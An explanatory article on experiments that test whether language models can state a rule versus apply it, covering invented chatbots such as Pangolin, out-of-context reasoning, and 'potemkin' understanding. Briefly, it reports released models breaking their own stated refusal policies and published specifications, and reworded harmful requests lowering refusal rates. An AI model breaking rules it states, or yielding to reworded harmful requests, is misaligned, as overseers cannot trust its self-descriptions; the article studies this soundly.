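# Measuring whether a language model knows a rule or uses it

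## What separates knowing a rule from using it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and it gets most of its abilities from the text its developers trained it on. Much of that text contains rules, which are general statements about what to do or answer in many cases, such as how to form a German plural or when a chatbot should refuse a request. A trained model can often recite such a rule when asked, but it may not follow the rule when a case comes up and nobody mentions it. Models also sometimes follow rules they cannot state. Since about 2023, researchers have built experiments that measure the two abilities separately, often by training a model on a rule they invented and then testing whether it can state the rule and whether it follows it.

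### Training and prompting

Developers build a model in stages. During *pretraining*, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another, so that it predicts the next word better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. It has absorbed a lot of information, but Anthropic's *Glossary* says such a model is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. In *finetuning*, developers train the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of texts to turn it into an assistant. Experimenters can use the same method to insert a made-up rule.

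People then use the model by giving it a *prompt*, the text it has to continue or answer. The *context window* is the text the model can refer to while it writes, including the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Anthropic compares the context window to working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of training text. The model can refer to a sentence in the context window word for word, but a sentence from training remains only as the small changes it made to the weights.

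Many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about coffee beans. A model that responds immediately answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model first lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates and then leans towards the beans. This complicates experiments on rules. A model that begins by writing "Pangolin answers in German, so I should use German" has put the rule into its context window, and from then on it is following that written sentence. Experimenters often forbid the chain of thought for that reason.

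One more piece of machinery matters for measurement. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and the software draws from these. The probability of a whole answer *a*, made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, after a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

If the first token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5, and the second has a probability of 0.8 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. An experimenter who measures this probability can detect changes that are hard to see in the model's answers. For example, finetuning might raise the chance of a German reply from one in a thousand to one in twenty, and the model would still answer in English nearly every time.

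### Restating and applying

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented a chatbot named Pangolin and finetuned models on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". Such a sentence is a *description*, a training text that states a rule without showing anyone follow it. A transcript of Pangolin replying in German to a question about the weather would be a *demonstration*. The finetuning data contained no demonstrations for Pangolin.

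After such training, an experimenter can run two kinds of test. In a *restating test*, the experimenter asks the model what the rule is, for instance which language Pangolin uses. In an *application test*, the experimenter sets a task that the model gets right only by following the rule, such as replying as Pangolin to "What's the weather like today?", and checks whether the reply is in German. The English sentence "Pangolin answers in German" would pass the first test but fail the second.

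| Outcome | Asked which language Pangolin uses | Asked about the weather as Pangolin | What to expect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and applies | "German" | Replies in German | What it says about the rule is some guide to what it will do, at least in cases like the tested ones |
| States only | "German" | Replies in English | It will pass a quiz on the rule and break the rule at work |
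| Applies only | Wrong answer, or none | Replies in German | It will keep to the rule in familiar cases, but questioning it will not bring the rule to light |
| Neither | Wrong answer, or none | Replies in English | The description left no usable trace, or both tests missed the trace it left |

If a model can state its rules but doesn't use them, even a long interview about those rules could falsely reassure the interviewer. Berglund and colleagues found that their models tended to recall a description more easily than they acted on it.

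The last row is hard to interpret because a model can fail a restating test when the question reverses the order of the sentence it was trained on. In the same paper, a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict that name after the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". It might well have produced the fact if the question had followed the order of the training sentence.

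The four rows also leave out differences of degree. A model that replies in German to thirty questions out of a hundred could belong in the first row or the second, depending on the experimenter's threshold. This is one reason to report rates alongside the classification.

### Reasoning that never appears on the page

A model that passes the application test has somehow gone from an English sentence in its training data to a German reply. Researchers usually call this out-of-context reasoning. Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, who co-wrote the Pangolin paper, has also written a primer on the subject. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not present in the context window. The reasoning may happen during training or in the forward pass, the single run of computation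 through the network that produces the next token.

Evans's first example is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" This is a *two-hop question*, which a model can answer only by combining two separately learned facts. A model that writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" and then names that year's winner, Camilo José Cela, has reasoned in context. If the model gives Cela's name straight away, Evans presumes it combined the two facts in its forward pass.

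Following an instruction in the prompt is a different process from using a rule learned in training. Berglund and colleagues compare three ways a model can produce the same German reply, which can't be told apart from the reply alone. The prompt may tell the model to answer in German, in which case it needs no training on the subject. Or the prompt may match a finetuning example exactly, and the model reproduces the answer it memorised. In the case that interests them, the prompt asks only how the AI of a fictitious company, Latent AI, would respond, without giving the instruction or the AI's name, "Pangolin". The model has to connect one training document, which says that Latent makes Pangolin, with another, which says that Pangolin answers in German, and then answer in German itself.

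Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary, which affects the table above. Berglund and colleagues described it as recalling facts *and using them*. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) later described it as the ability to recall specific training facts that are not in context, so a states-only model would already qualify.

A second disagreement is about what must be missing from the prompt. Evans counts long arithmetic done without intermediate steps as out-of-context reasoning, even though the question contains every number, because only the reasoning has to be absent. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, require the premises to come from training and stay out of the task prompt. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, likewise describe reasoning about facts that are not in the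 context window. The strictest definition, and the one that fits Pangolin best, is in Evans's slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, which keep the premises out of the prompt and also forbid a chain of thought.

None of these definitions provides a way to look inside a model and check. On whether a model reasoned or simply remembered the response, Evans says, "Often we do not know for sure." Researchers look for examples that are very unlikely to have been memorised, and he thinks the Taylor Swift question is probably one. That judgement depends on what text exists, and it can become outdated because commonly used examples are published with their answers, which later models may train on. An invented chatbot is safer, since no earlier text describes it, but the experimenter's finetuning data can still offer a *shortcut*, a way to get the right answer without using the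 rule.

### Models trained on their own rulebooks

The distinction matters more because developers teach conduct through long descriptions as well as demonstrations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. They write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution.

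Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report on this kind of training at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. A key risk, they write, is that the model may learn to recite the constitution perfectly without following it in its responses. Recall and behaviour improved together across their experimental models, which they take as a sign that the training taught more than recitation. But the models still gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Training on descriptions can also do harm if it changes behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the concern that models trained on depictions of misbehaving AI will come to misbehave in the same way.

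Evidence suggests that released models don't always follow the rules they state. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests in fresh conversations. The stated policy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was to refuse without exception in 36 categories, but its behaviour in those categories matched that policy on about 21% of test items on average. The behaviour of OpenAI's o4-mini matched its stated policies 80% of the time overall, but its answers about policy in 13 categories were too vague to test.

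These look like real cases of states only and (nearly) applies only. The numbers call for some caution, though. Llama refused 56% of the harmful requests in their original form and 19% after rewording, and the reworded requests outnumbered the originals twenty to one, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the mix. One of the four tested models, DeepSeek-V3.1, also sorted the stated policies into types, although Mittal describes it as external to the four. The study counts an answer such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that" as a failure to articulate a policy, but the model may have been able to state its rule and declined to.

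Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against the specifications their makers publish. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's specification, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs. Another Claude model judged compliance. Using other judges did not change the ranking of the tested models, but it changed a single model's compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not ask models to restate their constraints, so its figures do not show whether GPT-4o could have recited the ones it broke.

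### What a test has to support

A model's behaviour can match its description of that behaviour even when the description didn't guide it. The training method in *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model describe in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, scores its behaviour against that description, and rewards agreement. Agreement rose when the training changed only the behaviour, but it also rose when the training changed only the descriptions, which came to fit the behaviour.

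Training on demonstrations can also produce a model that both states a rule and applies it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2025) recounts an experiment in which models finetuned to pick risky options could, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky. Evans notes that the training data never mentioned risk.

So an experiment on descriptions has to support the narrower claim that the description caused the behaviour and that it did so through its content. *Out-of-context transfer* is a change in behaviour caused by a description that appeared in training but is not in the prompt.

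The first part is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Berglund and colleagues say that a model does this kind of reasoning if a training document influences its output, and they add in a footnote that the model must not have given the same answer without training on that document or another with the same information. Nobody can untrain a model and ask again, so the practical substitute is a *control model*, trained in the same way except for the description under test. Write *M*₁ for the model that saw the Pangolin description, *M*₀ for the control, *x* for a prompt that does not give the rule away and *g* for a reply in German. The first part then requires

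$$P_{M_1}(g \mid x) > P_{M_0}(g \mid x)$$

by more than chance would produce.

The inequality alone doesn't settle the second part. Suppose the finetuning text had read "The Pangolin chatbot never answers in German", which has almost the same words. If German replies became just as common after finetuning on that sentence, the model would be responding to "Pangolin" and "German" appearing close together, and the sentence's meaning would have no effect. If the model uses the content, changing the content should change the behaviour to match. For example, replacing "German" with "French" in the original description should produce replies in French.

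A model can meet both conditions without being able to state the rule. The restating test is most useful when a model fails the application test, because it helps show whether the model never stored the description or stored it but did not use it.

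## How are restating and applying a trained rule tested side by side?

Berglund and colleagues ran restating tests and application tests on the same invented chatbots, and later experimenters have reused both the chatbots and the method. The tests used GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, early models not trained to follow instructions, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still a useful example of how a paired measurement works and where it can mislead.

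### Seven chatbots with one rule each

The finetuning data described seven chatbots, each with its own rule, but contained no demonstrations of the rules. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers questions incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo picks a person's name out of a text, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

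In Experiment 1a, the researchers wrote one sentence for each chatbot and finetuned GPT-3-175B, the largest GPT-3 model, on 300 copies of each sentence for up to five passes through the data. They then asked 100 test questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but left out its rule. A typical prompt began "Pangolin is given the input", quoted a question about the weather, and ended with Pangolin's name and a colon for the model to continue. The researchers scored each reply 1 if it followed the rule correctly and 0 if it didn't, and their main result was the mean score over the seven chatbots.

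The finetuned model scored at most 6%, against 2% for the same model before finetuning. One pass through the data gave a better score than five. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference between 6% and 2% to noise in the automatic grading of one task. As far as they could tell, a model could be trained on the same sentence hundreds of times and not act on it at all.

Experiment 1b used the same rules but varied the wording of the descriptions. The researchers wrote five versions of each description by hand, then had ChatGPT produce more until they had 300 for each chatbot. They threw out any version that lacked required words such as "German", and checked by hand that none of the paraphrases included an example of the rule being followed. One paraphrase was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After one pass through this material, GPT-3-175B scored 17%.

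The researchers also added demonstrations for three chatbots outside the test, since a model might learn from these that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves and apply that to the seven. Without paraphrases, the demonstrations left the score no higher than the untrained model's. Paraphrases alone were enough to reach 17%. With the demonstrations included and the amount of data fixed, replacing only a tenth of the repeated descriptions with paraphrases raised the score clearly above 2%.

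The study doesn't establish why paraphrases help. Varied word order may help, because the 300 paraphrases will put "Pangolin" before "German" in some sentences and after it in others, so the model doesn't have to reverse a sentence to get from one word to the other. Another possible reason is that a model can learn to predict a single repeated sentence by memorising the string, which does little to connect the sentence's meaning to anything else. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

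### What later models do

Newer models have not made the problem go away, at least not the ones that researchers have tested in this way. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, replaced the chatbots with short Python functions that turn one whole number into another. The functions were machine-generated, so a model could not have met them before. Write *c* for the words that point to a function, such as its name, *s* for its code, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer. The training used two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

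$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log P(s \mid c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log P(y \mid c, x)$$

The first loss measures restating, since a model with a low value can reproduce the code when it sees the function's name, and the second measures applying, since a low value means the model can give the function's output for a particular input. Both losses are based on probabilities the model assigns after seeing the same name.

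Reducing the first loss did not reliably reduce the second. When Cook and colleagues trained open-weight Qwen3 models on the code of 100 functions and then asked for the functions' outputs, accuracy was low or close to zero. It rose to 37% for Qwen3-14B when the model had first trained on both code and worked examples for 100 other functions. Varied wording was again essential, this time in the prompts that introduced the code. Models also learned the functions better from code than from English descriptions of the same steps, though the difference was smaller for larger models.

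Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They trained each model on 300 generated questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Their Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly, and their own addition, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. To test whether the models could work backwards from behaviour to name, the researchers put replies in one chatbot's style into the conversation as if the model had written them, then asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

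GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, but it already did so 49% of the time with no replies to go on. It was less likely to call itself Axolotl after a run of vowel-heavy replies than before seeing any. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of inferring the right names. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could have described it from the replies in the prompt, without drawing on their training.

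GPT-4o and Qwen3 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to how those models would perform. Even so, success varied within a single model. With the same training method and amount of text for each chatbot, it connected one chatbot's name to its behaviour but failed with the other two.

### A keyword against a performance

To test restating, Berglund and colleagues asked about each chatbot's task in 50 prompts whose wording did not appear in the finetuning data. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. With enough training text, even the smallest models reached the top score. Application scores rose more slowly with extra text, especially in the small models. Larger models needed less text to improve at either task.

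Small models may well know the rules without using them, but the two scores don't establish this because they aren't directly comparable. A model passes the keyword test for Pangolin if the word "German" appears anywhere in its answer. A model that has only learned to associate "Pangolin" with "German" would pass, and it would presumably also pass if it wrote that Pangolin refuses to speak German. To pass the application test, it has to write a German reply that a language detector recognises.

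The mismatch is worse for Aardvark. The restating test accepts any description of Aardvark that mentions calling codes, but the application test requires the correct code for a particular country, such as Zimbabwe. A model that applies the rule but gets Zimbabwe's code wrong scores 0, the same as a model that never learned about Aardvark. The researchers note this ambiguity. A separate mark for replies of the right kind would partly fix it, because a wrong calling code would then count as an attempt to follow the rule. That mark would be closer to what the keyword test measures.

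The application tests also differ in what a model would score without applying the rule. For Narwhal, the scorer looked for the word "positive" or "negative" and rejected replies that contained both. A model that understood the format but guessed at random would get about half the answers right. GPT-3-175B got about 10% in one set of runs, so most of its replies probably contained neither word, or both. For Pangolin, a model that ignores the rule will score close to zero, because models rarely answer English prompts in German. A score of 10% would therefore be well below random guessing for Narwhal, but above what a model that ignores the rule would get for Pangolin.

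For Albatross, the researchers used ChatGPT as a grader and gave it worked examples. In one, the question is whether Australia is a continent, and the reply is "Yes, Albatross is programmed to respond with an incorrect 'Yes' or 'No' answer." The grader's instructions label this reply irrelevant, which is right for a test of applying the rule, since the reply doesn't follow it. But a keyword test of restating the rule would probably have passed the same sentence.

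The finding still stands that acting on a description was harder than recalling it. But some unknown part of the gap exists because the keyword test was the easier of the two.

### What an average over seven tasks hides

A model that always follows one of the seven rules and never follows the other six has a mean score of one seventh, or about 14%. The 17% in Experiment 1b is only slightly higher, so a reader can't tell from the mean alone whether the model followed each of the seven rules occasionally or followed one reliably.

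The paper's appendix breaks such averages down by task for models that saw 300 paraphrases for each chatbot and also 50 demonstrations for each of the three extra chatbots. Those demonstrations raised GPT-3-175B's overall score to 37%, so these are not the runs behind the 17%, but they show how the successes were distributed across tasks. Ada, Babbage and Curie are the smaller GPT-3 models, listed from smallest to largest. The GPT-3 scores for single tasks are rounded to the nearest 10%.

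| Chatbot and rule | GPT-3-175B | Curie | Babbage | Ada | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: repeats a fixed sentence | 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 98% | 76% |
| Raccoon: gives the antonym | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 31% | 51% |
| Aardvark: gives the calling code | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narwhal: judges positive or negative | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Kakapo: extracts the name | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
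| Pangolin: answers in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross: answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Mean | 37% | 29% | 14% | 10% | 23% | 22% |

Ada's 10% average and Babbage's 14% come almost entirely from one chatbot, Quokka, whose description already contains the reply it has to give. A model can succeed as Quokka by reciting its training text, so this test of application is very nearly a test of restating. Without Quokka, Ada and Babbage average below 2% and GPT-3-175B averages about 25%. The larger model still does better, and the small models apply the descriptions even less than their original averages suggest.

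Pangolin, the paper's standard example, ranks near the bottom because GPT-3-175B almost never answered in German in this test. Yet in the paper's harder two-document test, which used a slightly different prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. So the 0% reflects both the rule and the way the model was asked.

The two LLaMA models have almost identical means, 22% and 23%, but these averages obscure differences between tasks. LLaMA-7B did better on antonyms and had slight success with German, while LLaMA-13B did better as Quokka and Narwhal.

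The experiment has 700 application questions but only seven rules. Asking more questions about Pangolin makes the Pangolin score more precise but adds no evidence about how models treat rules in general. With seven rules, a model that newly learns to follow one of them perfectly gains 14 percentage points in its overall score.

### Rules in use that a model does not state

A model can also follow a rule but fail to state it correctly. Experiments on this usually train the model on examples of the rule, so that it has no stated rule to copy.

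*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports several side-by-side tests. In one, researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number or dividing it by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a random six-letter name. The training texts never defined a function, but when the researchers asked what a named function computes, the model could often write a correct definition in Python. It succeeded on most of the simple functions but had more trouble with those that combine multiplying and adding. It could also define functions with unusual constants, such as adding 883, which makes it less likely that it was just choosing from a few familiar definitions.

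A second task replaced the functions with places. The models learned distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the number stood for, the finetuned models answered correctly (for instance, Paris) 56% of the time on average. No single training text contained enough information to identify the city, so the models must have combined information from many texts.

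These successes show that training on examples can produce a rule the model can state. A third task shows a gap between applying functions and identifying them. The researchers picked two of five functions and gave neither a name. Each training text showed three inputs with their outputs from one of the two functions. The models learned to continue such texts almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked in a multiple-choice question which functions had been used.

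However, the near-perfect performance doesn't prove that the models were using the functions. Each input appeared with its output about 45 times per function during training, so the models could have memorized many of the answers. The restating test is more demanding here, because a model can continue the sequence from a memorized list of outputs but needs something more general to write down or pick out the function.

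*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) gives a clearer case of a model using a rule without restating it. The task is to translate between artificial languages using five phrasebooks. Each phrasebook lists pairs of characters in one alphabet and the pairs that replace them in the next. To translate a string, the model has to shift it by one character, split it into pairs, look up every pair in the first phrasebook, and then repeat these steps with the other four. Each character of the result depends on ten characters of the original, so the phrasebooks are very hard to work out from inputs and results alone.

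The researchers first taught Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to translate using phrasebooks in the prompt, with a different random set each time. Then they fixed one set and kept training. They left a random part of the relevant rules out of each prompt, so the model did better if it could supply the missing rules itself. They computed no loss on the rule text, so training never rewarded the model for writing a rule down. After this training, the model translated new strings perfectly with no phrasebook in the prompt.

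To test restating, Zhu and colleagues then gave the model the left side of a rule, in the same format as the phrasebooks, and checked whether it wrote the right side. Alphabets of ten characters allow 100 possible pairs, so a blind guess is right 1% of the time. The model's top answer was right 0.00% of the time for the first four phrasebooks and 0.20% for the fifth.

The model may have scored poorly because it had stopped producing the intermediate alphabets, since its finished translations use only the last one. The researchers tried to correct for this by blocking every character outside the correct alphabet. The success rate for the first four phrasebooks rose to 1.66%, still close to guessing. This explanation hardly applies to the fifth phrasebook, which leads into the final alphabet, because the model writes that alphabet all the time.

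The rules were nonetheless in the weights. In a version with eight-character alphabets, the researchers took the model from before it learned the fixed phrasebooks and replaced some of its layers (successive stages of computation) with layers from the trained model. They then gave it four of the five phrasebooks in the prompt, so if it translated correctly, the new layers must have supplied the missing one. A small group of layers was enough for each phrasebook, and the groups for different phrasebooks did not overlap.

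This is strong evidence that a model can store and use a rule yet fail to state it when asked directly. It is weaker evidence that nobody could get the model to state the rule, because the researchers tried one question format, two ways of choosing the answer and two kinds of filter, and left better prompting to future work. Brief further training on a few stated rules might also teach the model to write out the rest.

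### Why a failed restating test does not show that the rule is absent

Unlike most experiments, the phrasebook experiment had an independent check on what the model had stored. Without one, a wrong answer could result from how the question was worded rather than from a gap in what the model had stored, as with the reversed sentence about the mayor of Icardsville. Training on examples can sometimes avoid this problem. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could give a function's definition from its name and its name from a definition, though they had seen neither in training. The researchers suspect that working in both directions is easier with simple functions than with arbitrary links between invented people and offices, because the model already knows a lot about functions.

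How the experimenter measures the answer also matters, because a test that records only the chosen answer can miss much of what a model has learned. In another task from the same paper, models trained on the results of coin flips had to say whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Their accuracy was not high, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. Comparing these probabilities was enough to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

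Some rules prevent a model from restating them while it follows them. Quokka answers every input with the same sentence, so a model that follows Quokka's rule will give that sentence when the experimenter asks Quokka what its rule is. Albatross, in the version that says only "yes" or "no", can't explain its rule either. It would be safer to ask about the chatbot in the third person, so that the model has no reason to answer in character.

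That problem may have affected the second experiment by Imran and colleagues. They trained the GPT-4o model that had learned the chatbot descriptions for seven more rounds, each using replies with a larger share of words beginning with vowels. They gave the same training to a second GPT-4o model that hadn't seen the descriptions. The first model reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the second needed all seven. So the description made Axolotl's behaviour easier to learn.

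The model called itself Axolotl more often over the first two rounds, then less and less even as the behaviour grew stronger. From the sixth round on, it used the name less often than before the rounds began. The researchers suggest that the model may have forgotten older training as it took in new examples. They also asked the model about itself directly, and a model that avoids starting words with consonants will struggle to explain that it prefers "words that begin with vowels". This could lower its score for describing the behaviour, but it can't easily explain the decline in naming, because "Axolotl" begins with a vowel.

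Application tests can also give misleading results if they use only one prompt format. Berglund and colleagues tried seven formats on GPT-3-175B with the same kind of training data, and the average score ranged from 5% to 42%. The best format was the one used in the training demonstrations, and it left room for the model to write out its rule before replying. The two worst included a worked example from another chatbot, which they had added as a hint.

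### Building a fair pair

A fair comparison uses the same rule, finetuned model and name in both tests. For Aardvark, the restating test might ask how Aardvark would respond to a user who types the name of a country, and the application test would give Aardvark the name of a country. Neither question should repeat a sentence from the finetuning data, and each should come in several wordings. If the restating questions resemble the finetuning data and the application questions don't, some of the measured gap will come from the model's familiarity with the wording.

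The scoring is harder to match. The baseline in *Connecting the Dots* offers a way to do it. For each function, the researchers measured how often the model gave the correct definition when the prompt contained a randomly chosen function name. This catches models that favour one answer whatever the question, as GPT-4o did when it called itself Pangolin half the time without evidence. The same idea works for chatbots, and for both tests. Suppose there are *k* rules with names *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, and let *T*ᵢ stand for passing a given test for rule *i*. An experimenter can then compute

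$$D_i = P(T_i \mid n_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(T_i \mid n_j)$$

once for restating and once for applying. The first term is the ordinary pass rate. The second is the rate at which the model produces the same answer or behaviour under the other chatbots' names. A model that ignores the names gets 0 on average, and a model that always matches each name with its own rule gets 1.

A model might say "German" in 90% of answers about Pangolin, but also in 40% of answers about the other chatbots. It might reply in German to 30% of questions as Pangolin and never as another chatbot. Its raw scores would be 90% for restating and 30% for applying, a gap of 60 points. Subtracting the rates for the other chatbots gives 50% and 30%, which narrows the gap to 20 points. The other 40 points would come from the model's habit of saying "German" about other chatbots too.

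This correction doesn't make the tasks equally difficult. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code still can't score 1 on Aardvark's application test, so the experimenter also needs to test the model with the rule written in the prompt.

The results should then list both scores for each rule, because two averages can't show whether the rules a model states are the ones it applies. If a model states 60 out of 100 rules and applies 50, it might be able to state all 50 of the rules it applies, or as few as 10 of them.

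## Does a correct definition predict correct use?

Researchers who invent a chatbot know exactly what the model has read about the chatbot's rule. Researchers who test concepts a model picked up in pretraining, such as the haiku or the zero-sum game, don't have that control, but they have a large supply of ready-made rules and can test released models without training them. Asking for a definition is the restating test, and tasks that use the concept are the application tests.

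In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could use the concepts they defined correctly. One example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to write in it, produced words that didn't rhyme. It then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures *potemkins*, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

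### Why a definition is good evidence about people

A person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that human misunderstandings are few and follow consistent patterns like this one, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them all out. They call such a set of questions a *keystone*, and their usual keystone is a request for a definition.

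In symbols, let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation *f* gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Write *f*\* for the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ for all the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of strings for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

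The inference works only for interpretations in *F*ₕ. A model's interpretation comes from a different set, *F*ₗ, which may include functions that agree with *f*\* on the keystone and go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if the two sets are the same. (It would be enough for every interpretation open to a model to be open to people too.)

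The argument is valid, but its definition of understanding is very strict. A single mistake anywhere in *X* makes *f* differ from *f*\*, so under this definition a poet who once miscounts syllables doesn't understand the haiku. Any experiment has to use a rate of mistakes instead, so it matters how often people who define a concept correctly make mistakes on the same tasks.

### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

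The concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The models, released in 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%).

In the classification task, a model had to classify examples as true or false instances of a concept. The researchers wrote or collected the literary examples, and economics PhD students produced the game theory examples, with five true and five false examples per concept. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a particular bias.

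The generation task required an instance that also met extra conditions. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones that can't be improved for one player without hurting another). For the biases, it had to illustrate two and avoid a third.

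In the editing task, a model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. It might fill in the missing part of a haiku, or add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post to remove a bias.

### Correcting for guessing

The main result is a *potemkin rate*, the rate of failure on concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The three rates are on different scales, so the higher rate for classification doesn't mean that it is the hardest task.

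A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to make guessing score 1. If *e* is the share of wrong answers and *g* is the share that a guesser would get right, the corrected rate is

$$r = \frac{e}{1-g}$$

With *g* at 0.5, a classification rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The researchers didn't adjust the generation rate for guessing, because a guesser has almost no chance of producing a valid sonnet. The caption to their full results mentions the adjustment only for classification, which shows that they didn't adjust the editing rate either. Models therefore got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 27.5% of the classification tasks.

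The correction makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that knows 45 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 55 will get 27.5 wrong on average, and *r* recovers the 55. But a model with a consistent misconception isn't guessing, so this interpretation doesn't apply to it. The correction also assumes that guesses are right half the time. This holds for the balanced literary and game theory sets but may not hold for the Reddit posts, because the design didn't require equal numbers of yes and no labels.

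The results by subject are more informative than the totals. The table shows the share of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the classification figures halved to undo the scaling.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the lowest error rate in classification and the highest in generation, and the biases show the reverse. If the errors came only from missing concepts, the models should do badly on the same subjects in both tasks. The pattern fits better with differences between the tasks. Building a payoff table to specification takes a lot of calculation, and a Reddit post can be hard for anyone to classify. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing items, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects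 performance on payoff tables.

### Were the tasks harder than the definitions?

Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They reply that, qualitatively, people don't, and give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples can't show how common the mistakes are. They also didn't ask people to define the concepts and then attempt the same tasks. Many students who can define a Pareto-optimal outcome would probably struggle to build a table with exactly four of them.

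They also address the objection that one definition is too small a keystone. They note that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and some correct classifications, then tested the model on ten more classification questions. The larger keystones helped only modestly. If passing means getting all ten right, though, the standard is strict, because a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 35% of the time.

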